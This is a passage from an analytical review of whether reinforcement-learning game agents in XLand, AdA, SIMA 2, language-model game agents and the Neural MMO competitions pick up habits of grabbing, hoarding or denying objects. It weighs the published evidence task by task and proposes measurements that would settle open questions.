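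The agent might simply have favored yellow. The hand-written set includes two related tasks, where the rival's goal involves only purple or only black, that would help distinguish these possibilities.

| Rival wants | Free sphere that wins | What an agent that steals would take | What an agent drawn to yellow would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Purple | Yellow | Yellow |
| Purple | Black | Purple | Yellow, which loses |
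| Black | Yellow | Black | Yellow, which wins |

The agent earned some reward in all three tasks, but Stooke and colleagues describe its play only in the first, where an agent inclined to steal would behave the same as one that prefers yellow. They also don't report how often the theft occurred.

### Letting go

Stop Rolling is the hand-written task that most clearly penalises keeping an object. A purple sphere starts at the top of a slope, and the agent earns reward on each step when the sphere is neither touching the bottom floor nor held by the agent. Picking the sphere up helps by moving it away from the floor, but the agent earns no reward while holding it.

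The fourth-generation agent lifted the sphere and let it drop, earning reward briefly while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and tried to block its way down. It often trapped the sphere between its body and a wall and then collected reward for the rest of the episode without moving.

Both agents let go of the sphere, and the later one found a way to go long stretches without holding it. An agent with a rigid habit of keeping whatever it picked up would have held on and earned nothing, so this is good evidence that the words "not holding" in a goal can override any tendency to keep things. A weaker tendency could still have slowed the agents down. To detect it, a researcher would have to compare how long each agent held the sphere before every throw with how long a throw requires.

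In the first two generations of training, an agent that achieved its goal then earned reward for undoing it, so an agent that learned to hold a sphere also had to learn to release it.

Stay Where You Spawn would be an even better test, because the agent earns reward just for remaining in its initial position. If a cube lay within range, the task would be neutral, because players hold objects with a beam and the agent could pick up the cube without moving. If the nearest cube were across the room, the task would be adverse, because the agent would lose reward on every step it spent away from the start. But the paper gives only a tick for this task, which the agent would earn on the first step even if it spent the remaining 899 collecting cubes.

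### Leaving a contested sphere alone

Later stages of training gave the agents more competitive games and stronger opponents. Stooke and colleagues suspected that the agents still fought over objects less as training went on, and designed a small game to test this. If training had taught the agents to seize whatever a rival might want, the fighting should have increased.

The researchers saved 13 copies of the fifth-generation agent, one after every 10 billion steps of training, and paired each copy with every copy, including itself. Each of the 169 pairings played 1,000 episodes. One player earned reward when either the purple or the yellow sphere was on an orange floor, and the other when the yellow sphere was on a grey floor. Both players started equally far from the two spheres and could see the target floors from the start, so the first player's main reason to choose the purple sphere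 was to avoid interfering with the other player.

Copies that had trained longer left the yellow sphere alone more often. When each copy played against itself, the longer-trained copies scored no lower than the earlier ones, but not clearly higher either. The earliest copy kept going for the yellow sphere, and its score fell as it faced better-trained opponents.

These results count against a general habit of contesting objects, but a growing preference for purple, or for the side of the room where the purple sphere stood, would have looked the same as conflict avoidance. The yellow sphere was always the contested one, and although the main text mentions 1,000 worlds, the appendix specifies that this game used only one. The first player couldn't see the other's goal, so it could learn that yellow was contested only by watching the other player move. Swapping the colours and repeating the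 game in other worlds would show whether the agents were responding to the conflict.

If the restraint is genuine, it is odd that the same generation of agent stole a yellow sphere in rock-paper-scissors when purple would have worked. The rock-paper-scissors goal mentions what the rival is holding, whereas the first player's goal in the conflict game does not mention the rival. Whether an agent takes from a rival may therefore depend more on the goal's wording than on any settled tendency. This is only a guess, because the games also differ in other ways.

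Stooke and colleagues also built an XLand version of Chicken, a standard game about when to give way. Each player can cooperate or try to dominate, with these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player dominates |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1 each | Agent 1, other 2 |
| **Agent dominates** | Agent 2, other 1 | 0 each |

An XLand player can earn at most one point per step, so the payoffs here are the number of ways a player can earn that point. A player who dominates a cooperative player has two ways instead of one.

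The same 13 copies played this game in 1,000 test worlds. Copies that had trained longer cooperated more when they played against themselves. The agents tended to dominate copies from early in training. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation works only if both players are capable of it, so a skilled agent may find it hard to cooperate with a clumsy one. That would explain the dominance without assuming that the agents were inclined to exploit weaker players.

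Chicken also has little to do with holding things. The researchers defined every option by which players and objects could see one another. Dominating meant, roughly, seeing the yellow pyramid while the other player did not. A player might achieve this by denying its rival a view of the pyramid, which is somewhat like denying it an object, but neither player gained anything by picking up and keeping the pyramid.

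### Changing the goal midway

Another experiment comes closer to testing what an agent does with an object that is no longer useful. Stooke and colleagues drew 500 tasks from the automatically generated test games, each with a goal consisting of a single relation, such as being near a purple sphere. They ran the agent alongside a player that stood still, in episodes one and a half times the normal length. A third of the way through each episode, they changed the agent's goal and measured its score from then on.

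When its goal changed mid-episode, the agent scored almost exactly as well as a copy whose memory the researchers wiped at that moment, even though it had never experienced such a change. The researchers attribute this to the network's design, in which the memory records what the agent has seen without reference to the goal. The goal enters only at a later stage of processing, so a new one can take effect at once.

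The result is good evidence that a previous goal does not carry over. It is much weaker evidence about habits from training, because the agent with the wiped memory had the same trained network. If that network tended to pick up spare objects, both agents would do so, and the comparison would not show it.

Even an old goal could affect an agent's behavior without changing its score. Suppose the first goal is to hold a purple sphere and the second is to be near a yellow cube. An agent that carries the sphere to the cube scores the same as one that drops the sphere first. XLand's goals draw on 212 relations, of which only 18 concern holding an object, and nine of those concern what the other player holds. Most goals therefore do not depend directly on whether the agent is holding something.

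This makes the 500 tasks a promising test of whether agents keep useless objects. The agent's input indicates whether it is holding something, so a researcher could record this at every step. In runs where the goal changes from holding an object to seeing one, the researcher could count the steps until the agent lets go. An agent trained only on goals that never required holding could provide a baseline.

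### Throwing things when stuck

The XLand agents also handled objects with no obvious use. In one task, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor that no ramp reached. The agent had never faced this in training, because the algorithm that built the worlds ruled it out. It moved around a red block, then began throwing objects around. After about five seconds, a slab landed partly on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab and walked up it to the pyramid.

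Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have thrown objects to look for a ramp hidden under them, or because it had learned a rule of thumb to increase the disorder of its surroundings when it doesn't know what to do. If it was looking for a ramp, it picked up objects for a reason, even if the reason was mistaken. Following the rule of thumb would be a general habit, but one of disturbing objects rather than keeping them.

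How the agents learned makes the second reading quite plausible. *How DeepMind's generally capable agents were trained*, a forum explainer, points out that the training algorithm only reinforces actions that brought reward in similar situations, without directly predicting what will happen next, yet can produce agents that seem to plan ahead. DeepMind also rewarded early generations for achieving a goal and then undoing it, to make them interact more with the world. Either the algorithm or this reward could have left the agent with a tendency to move things around when nothing else worked.

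Throwing things was also sensible, whatever produced it. An agent with no route to its goal earns nothing by standing still, so it lost nothing by throwing things and occasionally solved the problem that way. To test whether the agent was searching for a ramp or merely moving things around, a researcher could fill the room with cubes too small to hide one. An agent searching for a ramp would have little reason to lift the cubes, so throwing them anyway would suggest that it was merely moving things around.

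Another episode suggests that the agent stops handling objects once it has met the goal. It had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other. It kept rearranging the cubes until, about 50 seconds into the episode, it found a working arrangement by chance. It then looked the cubes over and left them alone. The agent does not observe its reward, so it had to recognise the solution by sight. An agent that moved objects for the sake of moving them would probably have continued.

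The agents' failures give clearer evidence that a habit can persist where it no longer helps, although the habit isn't acquisitive. In some tasks, a chasm with no way out lay between the agent and its target, and Stooke and colleagues report that their agents fell in. No training world had contained such a trap, so the agents had never had reason to avoid one.

This fits the rule of thumb in *Building agents that know how to experiment*, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, that an agent will cope with changes in a feature of its tasks only if that feature varied in training. The newsletter argues that the XLand agents learned strategies for a specific class of XLand games rather than general strategies for solving problems. Training did vary whether holding an object helped, so by the same rule the agents should be fairly good at leaving objects alone in XLand. The rule doesn't support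 the same expectation for a different environment, or for a goal that the XLand vocabulary cannot express, such as moving all the pyramids near each other.

### How far to trust the clips

The tool-use result prompted a dispute over whether the researchers had shown only favourable evidence. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), a summary published with the paper, describes "glimpses of tool use" and shows several clips of agents reaching the purple pyramid in different ways. But in the paper's list of hand-written tasks, a cross beside Tool Use Climb 1, in which the agent must use objects to reach a higher floor, indicates that the agent never earned any reward there. One early reader asked whether the successes in the videos were real or cherry-picked.

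Readers suggested two ways to reconcile the evidence. The cross could be a mistake, since a chart in the summary appears to show some reward for tool use. Or the agents might sometimes build one ramp but fail when a task needs several, as the paper's discussion of failures indicates. The second suggestion explains the failures on harder tasks, but the list describes Tool Use Climb 1 as needing only one higher floor.

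The list also conflicts with the text on Tool Use Gap 1, in which the agent must reach an object across a gap. The task has a tick beside it, but the text reports that agents failed the gap tasks by falling in. An accidental swap of the marks for Climb 1 and Gap 1 would explain both conflicts, though nothing in the paper confirms this.

Even if the agents can build a ramp, the clips don't show how often they do. A hand-written world starts the same way every time, but the agent chooses its actions partly at random, so runs differ. If it succeeded in only 1 run in 20, about 60 runs would be enough to produce three successful clips. DeepMind acknowledges that the behaviours "often appear to be accidental" but says they occur consistently. The summary gives no success rate for the pyramid task, so it is unclear what "consistently" means.

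The same caution applies to the theft of the yellow sphere and to tagging. Observers are more likely to remember and report a theft than an agent walking past a cube it doesn't need, so videos will tend to make acquisitive behaviour look more common than it is. According to the forum explainer, the clips are also not typical of what the agents practised, because people wrote the show reel's goals to be easy to understand, while most training goals were random combinations of relations.

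Later work has set a higher standard for evidence about behaviour. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) tracked many behavioural measures while agents learned to forage in a world with predators. Early in training, the agents stayed near their starting point for long periods. After about 20,000 updates, several measures changed abruptly, but the usual reward curves only partly showed such changes. A change in grabbing could just as easily be missed in XLand's ticks and scores.

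Without such counts, the evidence from XLand is uneven:

| Behaviour | Standing of the evidence | Observation still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Taking objects or holding ground when the goal rewards it | Shown | None, but this is a skill rather than a habit |
| Letting go when the goal penalises holding | Shown in one kind of task | Time spent holding before each throw |
| Tagging anyone who holds a relevant object | Suggested; may be a precaution | Tagging of cooperative partners |
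| Taking a rival's object when a free one would do | Suggested by one task | Play against rivals that want purple or black |
| Disturbing objects when stuck | Suggested by one task | Throwing where it cannot help |
| Keeping an object after it becomes useless | Untested | Steps until release after a change of goal |
| Stockpiling several objects | Untested | Piles of objects that no goal mentions |
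| Defending ground that the goal does not reward | Untested | Pushing on a hilltop that players can share |

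## AdA and later game agents: whether a habit fades when it can be corrected during play

Stooke and colleagues' XLand agents could not observe their own reward, so an agent that carried a useless cube around had no evidence of how much this reduced its reward. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes an agent, AdA, that plays the same unseen task several times, observes its reward at every step and remembers its earlier attempts. If a habit reduces its reward, AdA has a chance to correct it during play.

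### Several attempts with one memory

Each attempt, called a trial, lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. The game then resets, but AdA keeps its memory until it moves on to another task. Its network's weights never change, unlike those of the retrained hide-and-seek agents, so any correction is lost when the next task begins. If AdA learns by the third trial to leave a cube alone, it will still start the next task with the old tendency as strong as before.

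A researcher could track whether a habit is corrected by calculating the surplus of irrelevant objects handled in each trial. The surplus would start above zero and shrink if the habit fades, or stay above zero if it persists. The Adaptive Agents Team measured reward instead, so most of the evidence about object handling is indirect.

AdA earns reward for as long as its goal is satisfied, so it earns more by reaching the goal sooner. In a 20-second trial, a second spent on a useless cube loses at most 5% of the possible reward. AdA would struggle to detect such a small loss, because its score on a single task varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of up to 0.43, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible score. Correction during play should therefore work best on habits that ruin a trial and have little effect on habits that only slow it down.

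### Rules that punish careless handling

The team trained AdA in XLand 2.0, which extends the original XLand with rules for transforming objects. Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of new objects. When the condition is met, the new objects replace the ones in the condition. Other conditions involve touching, holding or seeing an object. Some rules produce nothing, so the objects are lost. The designers can show AdA the whole rule, hide part of it, or reveal only that it exists.

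To make a training task, an algorithm chose a goal and then added a chain of rules that AdA had to trigger in order. It also added up to ten objects that played no part in the chain, along with "dead-end" rules. A dead-end rule never produces anything useful and may use up something the goal needs, so triggering one can make the goal impossible to reach for the rest of the trial. The team included these rules to create "pressure on the agent to avoid indiscriminately triggering all production rules".

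In the toy model's terms, dead ends increase the penalty for grabbing where it doesn't help. But the team notes that the vast majority of training and test tasks require lifting objects. Training therefore gave AdA a strong incentive to learn which objects to bring together, and a much weaker one to learn when not to lift anything.

### Thirty tasks for AdA and for people

The team wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand, kept them out of training and gave them to both AdA and 100 people. The people first practised on 23 other tasks. Because people remember earlier attempts, each person played each task only once, in an episode of one, two, three, five or eight trials. About 19 people played each combination of task and number of trials. Before each trial, they could take as long as they liked to read the goal and any visible rules.

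The researchers compared rewards in the last trial of each episode. The median score rose with the number of trials for both AdA and human players. Some of the human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. In the conference version of the paper, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) rescaled each group's scores to its own range to allow for such differences. AdA's curve then lay above the human one, so it improved at least as quickly as the human players did.

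In a larger test, Bauer and colleagues scored AdA on 1,000 generated tasks by comparing its reward with that of a copy fine-tuned on those tasks. With one trial, AdA scored above 0.8 on 40% of the tasks. By the 13th trial, it did so on 72%, and its 20th-percentile score had risen from 0.04 to 0.61. AdA could have made these large gains by learning the rules, finding shorter routes or leaving useless objects alone, and the scores do not show which of these it did.

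People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, such as Spacer Tool. In that task, the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object. AdA did better than people in a version of Small Workstation where all the rules were visible. The player must combine eight objects on a high plateau without knocking any over the edge, which probably takes finer control than people could manage.

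### One task, trial by trial

Bauer and colleagues looked most closely at the task Wrong Pair Disappears. AdA has to hold a black cube, but there is none at the start. A black cube appears when one pair of objects touches, but if another pair touches, both of those objects vanish. AdA is told only that the two rules exist. They write out the rules for an easier version, in which the two pairs share an object.

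Of the three objects, A and B make the cube, while B and C destroy each other. If there is only one of each, a player who brings B to C first can no longer make the cube in that trial. A player who doesn't know these rules is equally likely to start with any of the three pairs. One pair makes the cube, one makes it impossible, and one does nothing, which leaves an even chance with the two remaining pairs. The overall chance of success is 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2), or one half.

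In the episode that the team illustrates, each trial lasts 20 seconds:

| Trial | What AdA did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hit the dead end | 0 |
| 2 | Made the black cube | 13 |
| 3 | Made it again, more efficiently | 16 |

No player could have known which pair to avoid in the first trial, so the failure there doesn't show careless grabbing. Two later successes are also weak evidence of learning, since a player choosing pairs at random would manage both a quarter of the time. The averages are stronger evidence, because by the eighth trial AdA earned nearly as much as the fine-tuned agent, while a player still choosing at random would fail about half the time. AdA must have become more selective, at least about which objects it brought together.

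It is less clear whether AdA also stopped picking up objects that did no harm. The published maps of its route show when it was carrying something, so the team could have counted needless pickups in each trial, but did not report a count.

The Adaptive Agents Team describes AdA's early behaviour as structured exploration driven by hypotheses, but another of its experiments makes that description less certain. AdA receives the number of trials remaining as an input, so it could explore more when it has many left and seek immediate reward when it has only one. Yet its first-trial scores were almost identical in one-trial and eight-trial episodes. AdA may handle unfamiliar objects in much the same way however much time it has to use what it learns. The team suggests that this may be the best policy for these tasks, or that training discouraged AdA from sacrificing early reward.

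Four tasks in the set could help separate exploration from habit. According to the project's website, *Human-Timescale Adaptation*, they start in the same world with the same objects and number of hidden rules, so AdA can't tell them apart until it acts. One task requires all three rules, while in another, two of the three are dead ends. Any difference in how much AdA handles objects by the fifth trial must come from its experience during play. If it lifted as many objects in both tasks, that would suggest a habit that experience doesn't correct.

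### When lifting is the mistake

Several of the hand-written tasks penalize lifting itself, which puts an agent that picks things up by habit at a disadvantage.

| Task | Effect of lifting | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Push, Don't Lift | Destroys the object | Push the cubes with the body |
| Spacer Tool | Destroys the object, as does touching it | Push with a third object |
| Transform to Transport | Destroys the object, as does touching it | Turn one object into something safe to carry, then turn it back |
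| Don't Act | Destroys the object and ends all reward, as does touching it | Leave both objects alone |

AdA failed at Spacer Tool and Transform to Transport even after an expert human demonstrated them. The demonstrations used "prompting", in which AdA observes a successful first trial from its own viewpoint while someone else controls its body. A version of AdA fine-tuned on the hand-written tasks also failed at both.

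This could mean that AdA's habit of lifting persisted despite repeated punishment, but the tasks also require using one object to move another, which the team says is extremely rare in XLand. An agent that stopped lifting after the first trial but never learned to push with a tool would still score nothing. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by counting how often AdA destroyed an object by lifting it in each trial.

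Don't Act is a much better test because it requires no skill. AdA's goal is already satisfied when the trial begins, and it keeps earning reward until it lifts or touches one of the two objects in the world. AdA observes this reward, so even in the first trial it has nothing to gain from the objects. Its score shows how long it left them alone. In a hypothetical 20-second trial, an agent that touches an object after four seconds collects a fifth of the possible reward. If it collects all of the reward by the third trial, the habit has faded, but if it goes back to a fifth in the next episode, the habit is still in the weights. The AdA paper plots the agent's rewards on this task but doesn't discuss them. Some touches could be accidents, so a researcher would have to separate lifting from bumping.

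AdA's clearest leftover bias appeared in two navigation tasks with the same map. A yellow cube lies to the right and a black cube to the left, and the goal names one of them. With only a few trials, AdA did worse when the goal was the yellow cube, because it tended to go to the black one. After a demonstration, it went to the yellow cube in the second trial. This shows that one observed success can override a bias from training that persisted even though the goal named the right object. The team acknowledges that the bias may have been towards black cubes or towards the left. Swapping the two cubes would distinguish between these explanations.

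AdA offers no evidence about denial. A separate version trained partly with another player, but the two always had the same goal. On one unseen task, two copies of this version learned to pass objects to each other over a wall, so they could at least give up objects when the goal required it.

### What AdA needs to adapt

One of the team's ablations compared three kinds of memory, in networks of equal size, to test which let AdA improve between trials. A standard recurrent network, which compresses the past into a running summary, could not adapt. Adding attention, which lets the network look up particular past moments, recovered most of the full design's performance. An agent can presumably correct a habit only if it can connect a lost reward to its earlier actions.

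The length of training episodes also mattered. When AdA trained on episodes of up to six trials, it stopped improving after 13 trials. Training on episodes of up to 24 trials let it keep improving in episodes that lasted more than half an hour. An agent might therefore need long training episodes to learn to correct habits whose drawbacks only become apparent after many trials.

More varied training also helped. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on a pool of 200 million, and the larger of the two networks tested gained more from the bigger pool. Performance kept improving with network size when the worlds varied, but worsened beyond a certain size when every task took place in the same empty room. Neither experiment varied how often lifting did harm. No ablation removed the dead-end rules, though that would have been the most direct test of whether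 they taught AdA restraint.

AdA's main curriculum chose training tasks using a form of prioritized level replay, which one of the adversaries in Keys and Chests also used. It favoured tasks on which AdA still mispredicted its own reward in the last trial. This worked much better than choosing tasks at random, but it might overlook a steady habit. If AdA wasted five seconds on useless objects every time and correctly predicted the lower reward that resulted, the prediction error would be small and the curriculum would give the task low priority.

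Tasks in a simpler curriculum were chosen by comparing AdA with a policy that did nothing. One way a task could qualify was if AdA did clearly worse than the idle policy in at least three of ten runs, which would favour tasks where interfering with objects does harm. This curriculum also beat random selection, but it produced less improvement over many trials than the main curriculum did. The researchers compared only scores, so the curriculum that was better overall may not be better at removing habits.

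### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

AdA learned entirely from reward in one family of worlds. More recent game agents start from models that have already learned from text, images and human play, so their habits are harder to trace to a source. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays ordinary video games with a keyboard and mouse and follows instructions in everyday language, such as "gather wood". It uses one of Google's Gemini models and learned mostly from recordings of people playing, then from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. If it gathers too much wood, it may be copying the people in the recordings.

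The team kept ASKA, a survival game about building a Viking village, and Minecraft out of training for numerical tests. SIMA 2 succeeded at least sometimes in 26 of the 50 kinds of Minecraft task tested, compared with two for its predecessor. People new to the games succeeded on about 19% of attempts at a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% at a sample of the ASKA tasks. SIMA 2 also completed the opening of The Gunk, a story-driven game, under step-by-step human instruction, and found its way around photorealistic worlds that another model, Genie 3, generated as the agent moved.

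These games often reward gathering, so ordinary success in them doesn't show whether an agent gathers out of habit. To discourage needless action, the SIMA Team included moments of inactivity in the training examples so that SIMA 2 would stay still after finishing a task. In some tests, the agent also failed if it performed too many actions after completing its instruction. This comes close to testing for surplus behaviour, but the limit covers every kind of action and applies only after the task is done. An agent told to open a map could chop down three trees first and still pass.

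The team also let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA, with Gemini models setting tasks and scoring videos of its attempts from 0 to 100. The scoring guide covered both completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. The agent initially reached the pass mark of 50 on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and after several rounds of training it passed them all. This practice may have discouraged needless collecting, but the score does not show how much came from completing the task and how much from avoiding unnecessary actions. When the aim was progress through the game, the team told the task-setting model to focus on skills that included gathering resources, which could strengthen the habit of collecting.

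This practice changed the network's weights, unlike AdA's improvement between trials. SIMA 2 has a relatively short memory of its interactions, which limits how much it could correct within a long game. The team reports no separate measure of needless collecting or of keeping things from others.

Other broad tests have similar gaps. *Game-TARS* (2025) tests a general game agent on Minecraft tasks and browser games not seen in training, but an agent can complete a task and still gather more than it needs. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes GameWorld, which has 170 tasks in 34 games and allows 100 actions per task. If a task takes 40 actions, the agent can waste another 60 without failing. The survey also covers ARC-AGI-3, whose abstract games come without written instructions. Handling everything in sight may be a sensible way to begin such a game, as it is in AdA's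 first trial, so a habit would show only in what the agent does after working out the rules.

### Language models trained on one game and tested on another

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applies AdA's general approach, training an agent to learn during play, to a language model. The researchers trained the model on four kinds of household chore in a text game called ALFWorld, then tested it on two others: cooling an object and putting it away, and putting away two objects. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 58.1% and 36.0% of the time, respectively. The model trained to learn during play improved on these results by about 23% and 14%.

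That is good evidence of better transfer, but both new chores require the agent to pick things up, and one requires more objects than usual. An inclination to take too much would, if anything, help there. To test for needless taking, researchers would have to train the agent on pairs of objects and then ask it for only one.

Transfer between different games has been less consistent. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) describes a model trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and tested on FrozenLake, where a player must cross ice without falling into holes. The paper concludes that such transfer is difficult. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) reports more success between Minesweeper and FrozenLake. An agent trained on either game improved with practice at the other while its model's weights stayed fixed, much as AdA does. Neither experiment could reveal an acquisitive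 habit, because FrozenLake and Minesweeper contain nothing to stockpile.

*GlyphBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on Sokoban or Tetris improved a model's performance on other games, planning problems and WebShop, a simulated online shop. WebShop would be a good place to test for needless acquisition, because a researcher could ask for one item and count the extra purchases. But Sokoban and Tetris give a model little reason to learn to acquire things. A researcher could learn more by training one copy of a model in a survival game that rewards stockpiling and another in the same game with unlimited supplies, then giving both the same short shopping list in WebShop.

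## Neural MMO: competitions judged on unseen tasks, maps and opponents

Neural MMO is a research environment modelled on massively multiplayer online games. Its agents eat, fight, gather, equip themselves and trade, so they have far more to acquire than XLand's agents did. In 2023, its developers ran a competition that tested entries with new tasks, maps and opponents all at once. The scores are weak evidence about acquisitive habits, mainly because acquiring things was often part of the task or the reward.

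### A world with few worthless objects

*Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that the competition used. In it, 128 agents have to find food and water on an algorithmically generated map to stay alive. They can fight each other or scripted characters with melee, ranged or magic attacks. There are 16 types of item, including armour, weapons, tools, ammunition and rations, each in ten quality levels. Agents get items by gathering, defeating scripted characters or buying them on a map-wide market.

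In Neural MMO, agents use tools to gather resources, which become weapons, and use weapons to defeat enemies that carry armour and more tools. An item with no immediate use may be useful later, and an agent can sell what it doesn't need. Almost any item could therefore have value, which makes it hard to identify when an agent is taking more than it can use.

Earlier versions rewarded only survival. In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) gave agents one point for each step they stayed alive. Food was limited because one visit emptied a forest tile, which then had a 2.5% chance of regrowing on each step. When the researchers trained populations of up to 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents and then merged them, agents from larger populations consistently did better. When eight populations learned separately on one map, they tended to settle in different regions. The researchers describe this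 as avoiding competition. It also resembles holding territory, but their maps show only where each population went, not whether it kept others out.

In *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021) trained agents with a penalty for dying and no other reward. The agents learned to forage, then to fight one another, and finally to attack characters that dropped equipment and didn't fight back. Armour made survival easier, so collecting equipment helped the agents avoid the penalty.

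The researchers also ran trained agents on maps of a different size without further training, and recorded the average level of armour they obtained:

| | Tested on small maps | Tested on large maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on small maps | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Trained on large maps | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The map an agent played on mattered far more than the one it had trained on. The agent trained on large maps obtained almost no armour there, but on small maps it obtained nearly as much as the agent trained on small maps. A raw count of possessions can therefore reflect the map more than the agent, so agents have to be compared on the same map.

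Training on more maps did not discourage acquisition. An agent that trained on 16,384 maps defeated scripted characters for equipment three times as often as one that trained on 32. The researchers did not equalise training time, so the number of maps may not explain the difference. But equipment was useful on every map, so training on more of them gave the agent no reason to acquire less.

### New maps and opponents in 2022

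*Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports on a competition held at the IJCAI conference in 2022. Each entry controlled a team of eight agents on a map with 15 other teams. A team could earn up to 21 points for each of four tasks: exploring, improving its foraging skills, acquiring equipment and defeating other players. The tasks were the same in training and testing, so the competition tested only whether agents could cope with new maps and opponents.

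Entries played against increasingly strong opponents supplied by the organisers and, each week, against other entries. Some ranked high against the organisers' opponents in the first or second stage but lost their advantage against other entries. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting. They don't describe what these agents did wrong, so the drop could have come from a habit that no longer worked or from stronger opposition.

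Teams could also reach the same total score in different ways, so the total alone would not show whether a team was acquisitive or aggressive. Among four entries with about 69 of the 84 possible points, one did well at defeating players but had poor equipment, while another did well at foraging and acquiring equipment.

In a second competition that year, at the NeurIPS conference, the last team standing won. According to Suárez and colleagues, even the best entries did not learn to use all the game's systems. They suspected that the survival goal was too broad and favoured a few dominant strategies. For 2023, they gave each agent its own task.

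### 1,297 tasks for training and 63 for testing

*Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, August 2025) describes a training set of 1,297 tasks and a test set of 63. Many training tasks were easy, such as eating or drinking, and agents practised these more often. Most test tasks were hard. As in XLand, the policy received its goal as an input, in this case a list of numbers that a language model produced from the program code defining the task.

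The training and test tasks overlapped by 22.3% when the organisers compared only the type of task, such as equipping an item, and by 2.1% when they also compared details, such as which item and what level. The paper does not say what these are percentages of. The 2.1% can't be a share of the test tasks, because one task out of 63 is 1.6% and two are 3.2%. If it is a share of the training tasks, about 27 of them also appeared in the test set, so up to 27 of the 63 test tasks were not new.

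Entrants could change the network, the learning algorithm and the reward, but could train for at most eight hours on one A100 graphics processor. The organisers first had each entry control all 128 agents in 32 episodes on four maps. Nine entries that did much better than the organisers' baseline then competed in a final on 256 new maps. Each controlled 14 agents, and an untrained policy controlled the other two.

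| Entry | Tasks completed among copies | Tasks completed among rivals | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeru (co-winner) | 17.09% | 25.21% | 48% |
| Yao Feng (co-winner) | 16.56% | 24.88% | 50% |
| Saidinesh | 10.65% | 12.56% | 18% |
| Mori | 8.84% | 10.61% | 20% |
| Jimyhzhu | 8.14% | 10.07% | 24% |
| Baseline | 5.98% | 6.39% | 7% |

The winning agents completed about four times as many tasks as the baseline, which is good evidence that they had learned more transferable skills. But they still failed about three-quarters of the time, so an agent that never stockpiles gold in these tests may lack the skill rather than the inclination.

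### Most of the tasks require acquisition

An earlier paper lists all 63 test tasks. Choe, Sullivan and Suárez (2024), in *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents*, group them into six categories:

| Category | Number of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 44 | Equip a hat; harvest 20 arrows; put on a full set of melee equipment |
| Skills | 8 | Reach level 10 in fishing or in melee combat |
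| Market | 5 | Buy 20 items; hoard 100 gold |
| Combat | 3 | Defeat 20 players |
| Exploration | 2 | Reach a particular tile |
| Survival | 1 | Stay alive for 1,024 steps |

All 44 item tasks require an agent to obtain something, and five of the skill tasks concern gathering professions. Including the market tasks, collecting things helps in 54 of the 63 tasks, whether or not the agent does it out of habit.

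The other nine tasks are more promising, but taking things still makes a difference in them, so they are not neutral. An agent travelling to a distant tile benefits from food and armour. To find out whether an agent takes more than it needs, a researcher would have to count items that don't help with the journey, such as a second hat or a tool for a profession the agent never practises. Even then, the agent might plan to sell them.

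Results by task type would at least show where the winners improved. The final ran for 1,800 episodes, which gave each entry about 400 attempts at each task, but Choe and colleagues publish only the overall completion rates. Entries with very different abilities could have similar rates. An entry that always completed the 14 tasks of equipping a basic item, plus any two others, would score 25.4%, slightly higher than Takeru's score, even if it failed everything else.

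The 2024 paper also describes a scoring script that averages progress within each category and weights the six categories equally, so a perfect score on the single survival task counts as much as perfect scores on all 44 item tasks. The competition instead ranked agents by the number of tasks they completed. This made the item tasks together worth 44 times as much as the survival task, and strongly favoured agents that were good at obtaining things. The paper does not report the script's results by category.

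The organisers have released the top entries' code and trained policies, so researchers could still measure how much each agent gathers when its task doesn't call for gathering.

### What the entrants chose to reward

By default, an agent earned reward for progress on its task and for completing it. Progress on hard tasks was so rare that most of the top entrants added bonus rewards, a technique called reward shaping. Several of these bonuses rewarded agents for acquiring things, whatever their task was.

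| Entry | Bonuses beyond the task reward | Maps used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Takeru | Varied game events, including buying, selling and consuming items | 1,280 |
| Yao Feng | Health, experience, armour, damage inflicted and gold | 1,024 |
| Saidinesh | Kills, some skill levels, harvesting, giving and varied movement | 128 new ones per run |
| Mori | Health, game events and exploration | Not given |
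| Jimyhzhu | None beyond the default reward function | 256 |

The co-winners encouraged nearly opposite attitudes to spending. To discourage useless purchases, Yao Feng gave the agent a bonus proportional to the change in its gold. If the bonus were one point per gold piece, an agent would gain 10 points by selling a potion for 10 gold, then lose 8 by spending 8 gold on a ration it didn't need. The bonus thus discouraged needless purchases by rewarding another kind of needless acquisition, the accumulation of gold. Under Takeru's bonus for game events, the same purchase could earn the agent extra reward.

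The two entries nevertheless finished only 0.33 percentage points apart. Yao Feng also tried the organisers' version of the event bonus and did not find it very useful, whereas Takeru's developers saw a noticeable benefit across various tasks. The value of a bonus apparently depended on the rest of the design.

Both winners also prevented their agents from giving away items or gold. Takeru's developers considered gifts unhelpful because the competition didn't reward teamwork, and Yao Feng considered them a poor choice in most cases. The agents could still sell items, but because their designers had removed the option of giving, the absence of gifts is not evidence of a learned habit.

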